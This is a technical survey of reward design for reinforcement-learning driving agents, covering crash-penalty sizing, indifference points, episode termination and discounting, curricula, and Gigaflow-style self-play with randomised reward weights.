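| One driver's involvement in a police-reported crash | US, aged 60–69, 2014–15 | 668,000 | AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety |
| One driver's involvement in a police-reported crash | US, aged 16–17, 2014–15 | 112,000 | AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety |
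| Crash with a meaningful risk of injury | San Francisco ride-hail, 2016–18 | 137,000 | Cruise |
| Any crash, minor contacts included | San Francisco ride-hail, 2016–18 | 24,800 | Cruise |

Most of these rates count minor and fatal crashes equally, though fatal crashes are far rarer, at one per 146 million km in 2024. A fixed crash penalty also ignores severity, which is a reason to make the penalty grow with impact speed, as Roach's does.

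### Eight checks on a reward

Knox and colleagues examined whether published driving rewards made sense, regardless of the algorithm used to maximise them. They reviewed 19 papers and studied 10 of them closely, writing to the researchers for details the papers left out. From this work they produced a list of eight checks.

| Check | Warning sign | Finding or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, and none of the 8 studied closely discussed a guarantee |
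| Preference order | The reward ranks two trips differently from people | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference point | Driving pays at a crash rate that people would not tolerate | True of all 9 rewards |
| Learnable loopholes | A bad habit earns reward | A racing agent kept to the middle of the track, which cost it time |
| Missing outcomes | The reward leaves out something people care about | Passenger comfort |
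| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | Collision damage and repair costs |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the agent drives well | All 8 teams that described their process did this |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward, discount factor, ending conditions or step length | 9 of 10 papers |

A reward that fails any of the top four checks is faulty, while failing one of the bottom four is only grounds for suspicion. Trial-and-error design is especially relevant to crash penalties because a designer whose agent won't move will be tempted to lower the penalty until it does. The final penalty then reflects how well that agent could drive during tuning and has no connection with how bad a crash is.

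### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Almost everyone would prefer a car that stays parked to one that drives perfectly for half its route and then crashes, so a sound reward should give the parked car the higher return. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine of the ten papers, since collisions were impossible in the tenth. Seven of the nine rewards gave the car that crashed the higher return.

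The original CARLA reward, from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, is one of the seven. It gives 1 point per metre and 0.05 points for each km/h gained, and deducts up to 2 points for straying into another lane. Knox and colleagues read the formula as deducting at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, crosses into another lane and crashes halfway scores 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points, while a parked car scores 0.

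Some rewards also penalise waiting. One designed for driving through a roundabout deducts 10 points for a collision and 0.1 for every tenth of a second that passes. A car that stays parked until time runs out ends with −50 points, while a car that crashes halfway has 601.5.

In all seven cases, a completed trip earned at least twice as much as a crash halfway. The agents therefore still had good reason to avoid crashing, and these results don't mean that they learned to crash. One of the seven was also built for a racing game, where crashes hurt nobody. Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and route lengths for several papers, although they expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same overall picture. The check does show that these returns can't be used to judge whether a car should be on the road at all.

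### The indifference point

A reward can pass the parked-car check and still make driving worthwhile for a terrible driver. Suppose that a car completes its route with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. At the *indifference point*, driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(completed) + (1 − p) × G(crashed)

A car with this value of p completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and it also covers half a route on the trip that ends in the crash. The distance per crash is therefore

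(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

If the car crashes less often than this, driving has the higher return. If it crashes more often, it should stay parked.

The strictest of the nine rewards belongs to LeTS-Drive, a system for steering through crowds. It deducts 0.1 points per step, 0.1 for each change of speed and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. The test routes were about 40 metres long and the car averaged 1.35 m/s. A completed trip then has a return of −31, a car that stands still for the full two minutes gets −120, and a crash halfway gets about −2,342. (Knox and colleagues print −516 for the crash, which omits the speed term, but their value of p includes it.) The indifference point is

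p = (−120 + 2,342) ÷ (−31 + 2,342) = 0.96

That is about 25 completed trips per crash, or one crash every 1.02 km. The other reward that passed the parked-car check was for junctions with a blocked view. It deducts 10 points for a crash and gives 1 for arriving, so driving becomes worthwhile at one crash every 110 metres.

None of the nine rewards requires a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16–17-year-old, who crashes once per 3,000 km. Knox and colleagues write that a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as that teenager would be acceptable under even the strictest reward, though the rates they cite give a factor closer to 3,000. The human figure omits crashes not reported to the police, but including them would close only a small part of the gap.

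### How large a penalty would have to be

The same calculation can run backwards, from a crash rate to a penalty. Let the 1 km example route pay 100 points in all, spread evenly, and let a crash cost C points. A car that crashes halfway ends with 50 − C, and a parked car with zero. At the indifference point

100p + (1 − p)(50 − C) = 0, so p/(1 − p) = (C − 50)/100

The trip that ended in a crash adds half a route, which brings the distance to C/100 km per crash. A driver who covers more than that between crashes therefore scores higher by driving than by staying parked. This holds for C of at least 50, because with a smaller penalty even a driver certain to crash halfway scores higher than one who stays parked.

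C has to be 82.9 million points to put the threshold at the US average of 829,000 km, and 2.5 million points to put it at the San Francisco rate.

Knox and colleagues leave out discounting, which most training uses, but including it need not change the break-even distance. For each metre, the car earns 0.1 points and loses, on average, the crash penalty C times the risk of crashing in that metre. If that risk is the same in every metre, discounting shrinks the gain and the loss by the same factor, so driving still has a positive expected return only if the car averages more than C/100 km per crash.

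The US average is probably too strict a threshold, though. An indifference point is the crash rate at which a trip stops being worth making, and people drive because the benefit of their trips far outweighs the expected harm from crashing. US law gives a rough idea of the crash rates Americans tolerate. It allows 16-year-olds to drive sober, when they crash about once every 112,000 km, but not drunk, when they crash about once every 3,000 km. A threshold between these rates corresponds to a penalty between 300,000 and 11 million points.

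Knox and colleagues also suggest valuing every outcome in money, so that designers can measure crashes and progress in the same unit. US agencies already do this for deaths. The Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. The National Safety Council puts the cost of motor-vehicle injuries and damage in 2024 at $559 billion, or about $43,000 for each of its estimated 13.1 million crashes. If a kilometre of travel is worth a dollar to the passenger, the crash penalty should be 4.3 million points on the example scale. The dollar per kilometre is only an illustration, and the council's total covers costs such as lost wages, medical bills and repairs but not grief or pain. Even so, the result falls within the range that the law suggests.

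### Why the car then refuses to move

Suppose an untrained agent has a 2% chance of crashing at each step. With a crash penalty C of 82.9 million, each step of driving gains 0.1 points and loses an average of 1.66 million, while standing still incurs no penalty. Pressing the throttle therefore has a large negative advantage, so PPO makes it less and less likely, and the car soon stops moving. The policy can't improve because a stationary car provides no experience of steering or braking.

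The agent is in a sense right not to drive, since it is too dangerous. But it would have to become as safe as the average American driver before driving earned a net reward, and it gets no reward for what it learns before then. A penalty of 300,000 points would have the same effect on a beginner.

Large penalties cause a different problem once the agent can drive. On the example route each step covers one metre, so a car with the average human crash rate crashes once in 829 million steps. A training run of 300 million steps, the length of CaRL's, would contain 0.36 crashes on average. In most runs the penalty would never occur, and in the others a single crash would far outweigh every other reward in the run. The critic would have almost no data to learn when a crash is likely. Dividing all the rewards by a million would not help, because the ratio of the crash penalty to the progress reward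 would stay the same.

### Raising the penalty gradually

Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. The formula above limits how fast it can rise, because driving stays worthwhile only while the penalty, C, is below 100 times the distance per crash in kilometres. The penalty must therefore stay below 100 points for a policy that crashes every kilometre, and below 10,000 for one that crashes every 100 km.

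The lenient early penalty in this scheme is a temporary form of shaping. Once the penalty reaches its final value, the agent trains on the true reward, so the best policy is the intended one. Knox and colleagues did not test the idea. The later stages would be hard because crashes become rarer as the penalty for them grows. Designers could fill the training with dangerous scenes to make crashes more common, but then they could no longer measure the crash rate on ordinary roads directly from the training data.

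### Starting from a competent policy

If the car can already drive when reinforcement learning begins, it gains less by stopping. Behavioural cloning or earlier training with a lenient reward can supply a starting policy that can drive. Knox and colleagues mention good starting policies as a way to avoid the problem, and they cite standard textbook advice to put knowledge about how to behave into the initial policy rather than the reward.

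How much this helps depends on how good the starting policy is. The best cloned policy in Fu and colleagues' tests collided in 4.6% of eight-second scenes. At 10 m/s that is one collision every 1.7 km, so with any penalty above about 170 points the policy would score higher by staying parked. Replayed cars that could not react probably caused some of those collisions. Discounting nine-tenths of them would raise the limit to 1,700 points, still far short of 300,000. A competent starting policy therefore lets the designer begin with a higher penalty, but the designer still needs to raise it.

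### Capping the crash rate

*Constrained reinforcement learning* takes the size of the penalty out of the designer's hands. The designer sets a limit d on the expected number of crashes per trip, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return that respects it:

maximise J_reward subject to J_crash ≤ d

Here J_reward is the expected return without any crash penalty, and J_crash is the expected number of crashes per trip. The usual method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*. The policy is trained to maximise

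J_reward − λ(J_crash − d)

and after each round the program updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_crash − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Take a limit of one crash per 100 trips and η = 100. While the car crashes on half its trips, λ rises by 100 × (0.5 − 0.01) = 49 points per round. If the rate later falls to one crash per 200 trips, λ goes down by half a point per round. Over time it should settle near the smallest penalty that keeps the car within the limit.

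That penalty can be far lower than the indifference calculation gives. For a limit of one crash per 829,000 km on the example route, λ cannot settle above 82.9 million, because the car would then earn more reward by parking. It may settle much lower, since it only has to make careful driving more rewarding than careless driving. A small penalty is enough if careful driving barely reduces the car's progress.

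The agent may still learn to stay parked, because a parked car never crashes and so satisfies any crash limit. This can happen if λ rises too quickly while the policy is still poor. λ falls again while the car is stationary, but only by η × d per round, which is very slow when the limit d is strict.

The program also has to measure the crash rate before it can adjust λ. Being 95% confident that a policy crashes less than once per 829,000 km takes about 2.5 million km of driving without a crash. On the example route that is 2.5 billion steps, which take a little over two hours at PufferDrive's speed and about 11 months at CARLA's. With fewer steps per round, λ drifts down through long stretches without a crash and jumps after each crash. A strict limit is therefore practical only in the fastest simulators, and even there it covers only the average over the simulated scenes and doesn't guarantee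 that any particular trip is safe. Yang and colleagues' path optimiser works at the level of individual trips instead.

### Is it enough to rank driving policies correctly?

CaRL's reward fails the parked-car check because a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns none. Jaeger and colleagues keep the deduction small so that, early in training, an agent doesn't lose reward by starting to drive. They use it only to penalize some violations more than others.

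One defence of these rewards is that a company can decide whether a car should be on the road by counting crashes per kilometre in separate tests. Training then only has to pick the best of the policies that drive, so it doesn't matter how they compare with a parked car. CaRL's reward puts outcomes in the right order for this, giving 100 points for a completed trip and 49 for a crash halfway.

Knox and colleagues set a stricter standard for the reward, pointing out that people sometimes refuse to drive because the risk is too high, for example in severe weather. An agent can't learn to make that choice if its reward always favors setting out. A dispatcher could make the choice instead, but similar choices come up all the time once the car is moving.

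Suppose the car is waiting to cross a busy junction. It can go now, with some risk of a crash, or wait five seconds for a safe gap. Without discounting, CaRL's reward correctly favours waiting, because the route still earns 100 points after the delay and any risk of a crash lowers the expected return. With γ = 0.99, the open road ahead is worth about 10 points, and the five-second wait, which is 50 steps, reduces that to about 6. A crash forfeits the 10 points and incurs a penalty of 1 more. Leaving aside the reward's other deductions, going now has the higher expected return as long as the risk of a crash is below 36%.

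No passenger would accept that risk of a crash to save five seconds, so CaRL's discounted reward can rank the worse of two ways of driving above the better one. Deducting 1,000 points for a crash lowers the break-even risk to 0.4%, and deducting 4.3 million lowers it to about one in a million. A discount factor closer to 1 also helps, because it makes the loss from waiting smaller relative to the loss of the rest of the trip.

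A small crash penalty is a sensible way to get an untrained agent moving, but there is little reason to keep it small once the agent can drive. Raising it then would fix choices like the one at the junction, even if it never reached the millions of points implied by the parked-car comparison.

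## Starting, ending and timing episodes

When a crash ends the episode, the agent often loses more from the reward it can no longer earn than from the crash penalty. The amount of reward it misses depends on which events end an episode and on how heavily the discount factor shrinks later rewards.

### What a crash costs when it ends the episode

On the example route, with one point per metre and γ = 0.99, an agent whose crash ends the episode loses about 100 discounted points, even if the reward includes no crash penalty. *ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) calls this loss the "hidden collision penalty".

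The hidden penalty for crashing grows as the agent improves. A beginner with a 2% chance of crashing at each step has only about 34 points of future reward to lose. Ending the episode at a crash therefore has a little of the same effect as the gradually rising penalty that Knox and colleagues proposed.

The hidden penalty is the right size only if driving really stops after a crash. Honda and colleagues train a one-tenth-scale car on an indoor track, where a separate controller can usually get it moving again within seconds. If recovery takes τ steps, the car loses only a fraction 1 − γ^τ of the reward it would otherwise earn. With γ = 0.99 and a recovery of 30 steps, the loss is 26%, so ending the episode makes the penalty almost four times as large as the actual loss. This matters in racing because the fastest line passes close to the walls.

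Their remedy is to set the critic's target to the reward for the action that caused the crash, plus γ^L times the critic's forecast for the state after recovery, where L is the number of steps until the trained policy drives again. In simulation and on the real car, this policy learned to drive substantially faster than one trained with each crash treated as the end of an episode. If the target ignores the recovery time, the critic makes the opposite error and overestimates the rewards that follow a crash.

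A crash on a public road ends the trip, so it is more realistic for an agent that crashes to lose the rest of its reward. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) give this reason in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* for ending an agent's episode at a crash. They end episodes this way only for agents with a high crash penalty, because they want some careless drivers in the traffic. There is little systematic evidence on the choice. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, describes the question of how collisions should end episodes as "systematically unexamined".

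Ending episodes for minor violations can rule out sensible driving. *InDRiVE* (2025), which trains an agent in CARLA, ends the episode the first time the car crosses a lane marking. On the example route, passing the stopped van would therefore end the episode. Waiting behind it would too, because a minute below 1 km/h counts as a stall. CaRL's reward lets the episode continue while the car passes.

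### Per-step rewards and the wrong sign

Designers often deduct a small amount at every step to discourage delay. Suppose the deduction is 0.01 points, a crash loses 5 points and the car has 1,000 steps left to drive. Without discounting, driving to the end loses 10 points and crashing immediately loses only 5, so crashing is better. An arrival reward of more than 5 points reverses the order for a car that can complete the route. But early in training the car almost never arrives, so it may first learn to crash.

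Discounting can hide this problem. With γ = 0.99, the thousand deductions add up to only 1 point, and crashing is clearly worse. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the total to 6.3, which makes crashing the better option again. The per-step penalty therefore needs rechecking whenever the discount factor is raised.

A positive reward at every step creates the opposite problem, because the agent gains by prolonging the episode. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots that received a bonus for each step they stayed upright. One agent trained without discounting learned to stay where it was and collect the bonus.

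In driving, such a bonus can even discourage the agent from arriving. If reaching the destination ends the episode, an agent that doesn't discount future rewards gets the most reward by stopping just short of the destination and arriving at the last moment. *DriveZero* rewards good driving at every step but avoids this problem by letting the episode continue after the car reaches its goal.

### Crashes and time limits

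*Termination* means that an episode ends because something happened in the world, such as a crash. *Truncation* means that it ends only because time ran out. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, keeps the two signals separate because they have different implications for future reward. After a termination there is nothing more to earn. After a truncation the car could have kept driving, so the training program should add the critic's estimate of what it would have earned. Pardo and colleagues give the critic this target:

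target = r, if the episode terminated

target = r + γV(next state), otherwise, including when time runs out

Suppose the car is cruising along an open road when the episode reaches its time limit, and the critic predicts 100 points. With a reward of 1 for the last step and a discount factor of 0.99, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, so the last action has an advantage of zero. If the program treats the time limit as a termination, the target is 1 and the advantage is −99. PPO then makes the last action less probable, even though it was as good as the critic predicted.

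The mistake also affects earlier steps, and it does more damage in short episodes. A car t steps from the time limit can earn only 100 × (1 − 0.99^t) points before the episode ends. In the 150-step episodes that Cornelisse and colleagues use, this would average about 49 points instead of 100, so a crash would appear to lose only about half the points it really does. With 1,000 steps, the average would be 90.

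Adding the last state's value lets an agent learn long tasks from short episodes. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot this way in episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

The correction is easy to get wrong in code. Programs usually store recorded steps one after another, so the entry after a time limit is the first state of the next episode. *rl-triton* (2026), a paper on software for these calculations, points out that this entry can't serve as the continuation. The program has to supply the value of the interrupted episode's last state separately. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues add this value when training Gigaflow, and so do Sisask and colleagues, whose episodes last 20, 30 or 40 seconds. *InDRiVE* lists its 1,000-step limit as a termination, alongside collisions.

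Some tasks have a real deadline, and in those the agent needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a car in a slow queue that must reach an exit before time runs out. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of causing a crash.

When the exit is one place away and one step remains, the car should overtake. With two steps left, it should wait first and overtake only if the queue doesn't move. This plan succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking straight away and again if necessary. An agent that isn't given the remaining time can't tell the two cases apart, so it learns a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking.

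A car on an ordinary road has no such deadline, so it shouldn't learn to take more risks as an episode nears its end. As a compromise, Jaeger and colleagues give the remaining time to the critic but not to the policy when they train CaRL in the CARLA simulator. The critic can then account for the limit in its predictions, while the policy can't react to the time left. They added the remaining time along with several other inputs to the critic, and the driving score barely changed, from 42 to 41.

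### The survival bonus in nuPlan

Every nuPlan scene lasts 15 seconds, even if the car completes its route sooner. Under CaRL's original reward, a fast car could therefore earn all its reward early and then have little reason to avoid a crash. Jaeger and colleagues found that agents drove aggressively, putting quick progress ahead of avoiding collisions. Adding the value of the last state would not have helped, because a car that has finished its route has no more reward to earn.

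They therefore changed the reward to

r* = (1 − s) × r + s × 100/N

where r is the original reward, N = 150 is the number of steps in a scene and s = 0.6 is the share of the total that goes to survival. Each step without a serious violation now earns 0.4 points. A perfect drive still earns 100 points, 60 of them for surviving and 40 for completing the route.

If the car completes its route after 10 seconds, it loses at most 1 point by crashing at that moment under the original reward. With the bonus, it also loses the 20 points it would have earned for surviving another 50 steps, or about 16 after discounting at γ = 0.99.

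The bonus also reverses the parked-car comparison from the previous section. Ignoring discounting, a car that stops at the start of the scene collects 60 points, while one that crashes halfway along its route and halfway through the scene collects about 50. The usual danger of a positive per-step reward is limited here because the car can't make the scene last longer and misses out on the 40 points for the route if it stays parked.

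*DriveZero* uses a similar arrangement. At each step, it multiplies six scores for safety, comfort and compliance with the rules, and divides the product by 110, the number of steps in an episode. Perfect driving therefore earns 1 point over a full episode, plus a bonus for reaching the goal.

### Discounting and the red light

CaRL's reward has no term for arriving quickly, because Jaeger and colleagues rely on discounting to make the agent hurry. This effect depends heavily on the discount factor. At the start of the example route, the arrival reward of 100 points is 1,000 steps away, so it is worth about 37 points with γ = 0.999 but only about 0.004 with γ = 0.99, far too little to guide the agent.

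The effect of discounting also depends on the length of a step. Agents in Gigaflow make a decision every 0.3 seconds, so the same 100-second trip takes 333 steps. With γ = 0.99 per step, the arrival reward would be worth 3.5 points at the start, roughly 800 times as much as with 0.1-second steps. Discount factors from different projects are therefore comparable only after converting them to the same length of time.

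Strong discounting can lead an agent to run red lights. For example, a car might be waiting at a light that will stay red for another 30 seconds, with a destination worth 100 points just beyond it. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, waiting reduces the value of arriving to 4.9 points. If the penalty for running the light is less than 95 points and the episode continues, the agent gets a higher return by running it. The table gives the smallest penalty that makes waiting the better choice, ignoring the risk of a crash.

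| Time left on red | γ = 0.99, steps of 0.1 s | γ = 0.99, steps of 0.3 s | γ = 0.999, steps of 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 18 points | 6 points | 2 points |
| 10 seconds | 63 points | 28 points | 10 points |
| 30 seconds | 95 points | 63 points | 26 points |

To counter the impatience that discounting causes, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limit red phases to 10 seconds in Gigaflow's training. They report that the trained agents also wait at the much longer red lights that occasionally appear in benchmarks. This is plausible, because the policy has no memory, so the time it has already waited can't affect its actions. Sisask and colleagues also limit every light state to 10 seconds.

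Gigaflow's reward includes a small penalty for every step, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues switch it off while the car is stationary. Otherwise it would discourage waiting even more and give the agent another reason to run red lights. Switching it off also means the agent is penalized less for standing still than for moving, so it needs other rewards to get it going.

A larger discount factor also reduces impatience, but it helps less when the reward comes from distance driven. On an endless road that earns one point per metre, a car that waits 30 seconds at a red light loses 95 points with γ = 0.99 and 259 with γ = 0.999. With the larger factor, the loss is a smaller share of the future reward, but a fixed penalty for running the light would have to be larger to outweigh it. CaRL avoids this difficulty by ending the episode when the car runs a red light. The car then earns more by waiting,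 however heavily the reward beyond the light is discounted, because running the light forfeits all of that reward.

Large discount factors also make learning harder. In experiments by Pardo and colleagues, PPO agents that couldn't see the remaining time often failed badly without discounting (γ = 1). Honda and colleagues note that as γ approaches 1, the critic's forecasts for all states contain a large common amount, which can destabilise learning. They remove this amount by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward.

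Long red phases also made Roach more likely to wait at green lights, so a designer has to consider light timing and the reward together.

### Where episodes begin

The starting position determines what the agent practises. If every episode began at the same junction, an untrained agent that kept crashing after 50 metres would never reach the rest of the town. The simplest solution is to place cars at random. Sisask and colleagues pick a 200-by-200-metre square of the city of Tartu and place 32 vehicles in it, at least 15 metres apart. Most point along their lane and move slowly, and a tenth are parked. Gigaflow also places its cars and their destinations at random.

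Random starts take more work in CARLA. The simulator came with too few hand-made training scenes, so Jaeger and colleagues wrote a program that generates random 1 km routes and tries to place a dangerous situation roughly every 100 metres. Restarting can also take up to a minute, enough time for about 5,000 training steps. The team reduced the delay by keeping each simulator in a single town and computing the routes in advance.

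Episodes start more realistically from recorded scenes. Jaeger and colleagues used about 269,000 of them for nuPlan. The car is already moving when these scenes begin, which also prevents it from learning to never set off.

But once the agent departs from the recording, a car that enters the scene late may appear right in front of the agent or inside it. *DriveZero* therefore inserts a late car only if the agent is within 5 metres of the recorded driver's position and about 20 degrees of their heading, and the new car wouldn't hit anyone.

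Recorded starts are mostly positions that competent drivers get into. A designer can perturb them, for example by moving the car half a metre sideways or turning it a few degrees, so that the agent practises recovering. The change has to leave room to recover, because an agent learns little from a crash it can't avoid.

Another option is to restart episodes shortly before an earlier failure. If the car crashes at step 400, restarting it at step 370 allows about 13 new attempts in the time that one attempt from the beginning would take. *DRARL* (2025) applies a related idea in CARLA, using disengagements, in which a human takes over from the automated system, to improve a policy.

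Think2Drive, an earlier CARLA agent, instead reuses recorded steps. Half of its training samples come from the last 64 frames before an episode ended. It scored only 7 out of 100 when Jaeger and colleagues reproduced it, but they had to guess several settings, so this result is weak evidence about the sampling method.

*Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* cites earlier work in which restarting all parallel simulators together harmed learning by making the data change over time. Staggering the restarts restored variety in the data.

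### Choosing scenes by difficulty

A *curriculum* changes the mixture of starting scenes as the agent improves. Early versions followed a fixed plan, such as adding traffic in stages. *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticises such plans for adding vehicles without varying their behaviour. Newer curricula choose scenes automatically. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) describes methods that choose scenes according to past rewards or the size of the critic's errors, and objects that these methods respond only to what has already happened in training.

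Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, tested automatic scene selection in GPUDrive, a fast object-level simulator that uses Waymo's recorded scenes. The usual method selects every scene with equal probability, so a skilled agent spends most of its time on scenes it has already mastered. Their program scores each scene after the agents have driven it, keeps the highest-scoring scenes in a buffer, and mixes these with new ones. It also favours scenes it hasn't used for a while, because their scores may be out of date.

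One of the scores Koprulu and colleagues tested is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of cars that reach their goals. A scene in which half of the cars succeed scores 0.25, while one with 99% success scores about 0.01. A scene in which no car succeeds scores zero, so the program doesn't waste time on impossible scenes. Scores based on the critic's errors don't exclude impossible scenes in this way, and earlier researchers they cite found such scores unreliable when rewards are rare.

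With a curriculum, the agents reached a 99% success rate a billion steps earlier than with uniform selection, and in 77% less time. Choosing the scenes took about 1% of the training time. The automatic curricula also beat simpler ones based on fixed rules, with one exception in the largest experiment. The main gain was speed, since agents trained with uniform selection also reached 99% eventually, but a designer with a fixed budget could use the time saved for rarer and more dangerous scenes.

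## Self-play with randomised reward weights: Gigaflow and an attempt to reproduce it

How much a car learns from a scene also depends on who drives the other cars. IDM cars give way too readily, and replayed cars can't react at all. *Self-play* avoids both problems by letting the policy under training drive every car in the scene. The traffic then reacts and becomes more capable as the policy improves. Self-play also produces more data, because every car adds to the recorded steps.

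The danger of self-play is that the policy comes to rely on other cars driving exactly as it does. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that this happens under standard rewards. In crowded scenes, their PPO policy with a simple fixed reward scored 60 out of 100 among its copies, 47 among IDM cars and 39 among replayed human drives. The scores of the rule-based planner PDM-Closed, which never trained against other cars, also fell across the same three kinds of traffic, from 29 to 24 to 21, so much of the PPO policy's drop seems to come from harder traffic. The PPO policy's collisions also rose tenfold among IDM cars, which is more direct evidence of overfitting.

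### A reward with three terms

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, tested how well self-play works with a very simple reward. A car earns 1 point for coming within 2 metres of its goal, and loses 0.75 points for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. The cars start from recorded positions in Waymo's nine-second clips, and each car's goal is the point where the recorded driver ended up. A single small network, with about 50,000 adjustable weights and no memory, controls up to 64 cars at once. It receives information about the area within 50 metres of each car.

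Training took a day on one GPU. In 10,000 unseen scenes, an average of 99.81% of cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. These averages include many cars that started almost at their goals. In a count that excluded those cars, 99.4% reached their goals, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road.

This is still far from human driving. At least one car failed in about 9% of the scenes, and Cornelisse and colleagues put the crash rate at roughly one every 30 minutes, or one every 18 km at 10 m/s. The scenes also had no traffic lights, pedestrians or cyclists.

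Many of the worst failures happened in roundabouts, tight corners and crowded junctions where one car has to let another pass. Cars with distant goals also took risks to arrive before the nine seconds ran out. When the researchers placed goals behind the cars in 13 scenes, the success rate fell from 100% to 53.5%. Another 15 minutes of training on those scenes brought it back to 100%, so the network could learn to turn round but had rarely needed to.

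In this set-up an episode continues after a collision. Ignoring discounting, a car that hits one vehicle and then reaches its goal earns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 points, which is more than a parked car earns. A heavier penalty would make this collision worse than staying parked, but it could stop untrained cars from moving. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest countering that with more random exploration. Another option is to remove a car when it collides without deducting points, so that it loses only the chance to reach its goal.

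### Gigaflow's roads and rewards

Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built at Apple, also uses self-play, but with far more variety. It places between 1 and 150 road users at random on one of eight CARLA maps, which have 136 km of road in total. It stretches, skews and mirrors these maps to make 128 variants. Each road user gets a random destination with up to three waypoints.

One network of three million weights drives all the road users, and a critic of the same size predicts their returns. The road users range in length from 0.8 metres, about the size of a pedestrian, to 7 metres, about the size of a small truck. Every 0.3 seconds the network chooses one of 12 actions, each combining a change in forward acceleration with a change in sideways acceleration. During training it receives the positions, sizes and velocities of the 20 nearest road users, along with information about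 the road and the traffic lights.

The reward has nine terms:

| Term | What it rewards or penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching a waypoint or the destination | Fixed, but the required precision varies |
| Collision | Hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, with a larger penalty at speed | Random |
| Off-road | Leaving the road | Random |
| Comfort | Exceeding limits on acceleration and jerk | Random, 0 to 0.1 |
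| Lane | Driving in the right direction and near a preferred position in the lane | Random, with the preferred position up to 0.5 m off centre |
| Velocity | Moving forward faster than 2.5 m/s | Fixed, 0.0025 per second |
| Reverse | Driving backwards | Random, 0.00025 to 0.0075 per second |
| Stop line | Crossing the line at a red light | Random, 0 to 1 |
| Time | Each moment spent moving | Fixed, 0.000025 per second |

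Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic, although it has more terms than Roach's. The velocity term is mainly for shaping. It sped up early learning and helped the cars avoid gridlock.

### Weights that only one driver can see

At the start of each episode, the program draws new reward weights for every road user. The network's observation includes the weights of the road user it is driving, but not anyone else's weights or goals.

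Suppose a goal worth 1 point lies just beyond a light that will stay red for 10 seconds, or about 33 steps. With Gigaflow's discount factor of 0.999, waiting reduces the value of the goal by about 0.03 points. Ignoring the other reward terms, a driver gains by running the light if its stop-line weight is below about 0.03. The weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 3% of drivers would run this light. If it stayed red for a minute, about 18% would, which is one reason to keep red phases short in training.

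Because the network receives its own reward weight as an input, it can control both a careful driver and a reckless one in the same scene. Without that input, it would have to drive the same way in both cases. It doesn't receive the other drivers' weights, so it has to allow for the possibility that an approaching car won't stop.

After training, an engineer can also choose a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining. For the long test in which Gigaflow's cars averaged 3 million km between incidents, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave every driver a collision weight of 3 and a stop-line weight of 1. They also drew 200 random sets of weights and compared the resulting drives in nuPlan scenes. The preferred position in the lane affected the path most, partly because it influenced which lane the car chose.

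Sisask and colleagues, who built their own version of the system in Tartu, checked whether randomising the weights made drivers behave differently. Pairs in which both cars had collision weights below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. At least one car had such a low weight in 49% of collisions, compared with the 19% that random pairing would give. The off-road weight had less effect. Cars with very low off-road weights left the road more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 made no difference.

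### Drivers who make mistakes

A driver with a low collision weight takes risks, but it still sees the other cars and acts on purpose. Real drivers also make mistakes, so Gigaflow degrades some of its drivers. Up to 5% sometimes can't see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard at random moments before driving on. The network's inputs don't reveal that it is driving one of these cars, and the cars can't be identified from their earlier driving. The program leaves their steps out of the training data, so the policy learns to cope with erratic drivers without learning to drive like them.

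The program also makes traffic lights unreliable. It switches off all the lights in a fifth of episodes, removes some individual lights in the others, and leaves a few permanently green. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say this helps in nuPlan, where the recorded light colours are often wrong.

### Discarding the uneventful steps

Most driving is uneventful, and PPO learns little from it. On a straight, empty road the critic's forecast is usually accurate, so the advantage is close to zero and training on such driving hardly changes the network.

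Gigaflow therefore uses *advantage filtering*. The program keeps a running average of the largest absolute advantage in each batch and discards every step whose absolute advantage is less than 1% of that average. In the earlier example of a car ahead that starts to brake, the two actions had advantages of 10 and −9.7. If the running average is 10, the program keeps both steps but discards a step on the open road with an advantage of 0.02.

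The filter removes about 80% of the steps on average. This raises training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second, because the program doesn't compute updates for the discarded steps. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues expected only this gain in speed, but the final policy was also better. Without the filter, the score on one CARLA benchmark levelled off much lower, and up to 5% of trips in self-play ran out of time.

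### What the cars learned, and when

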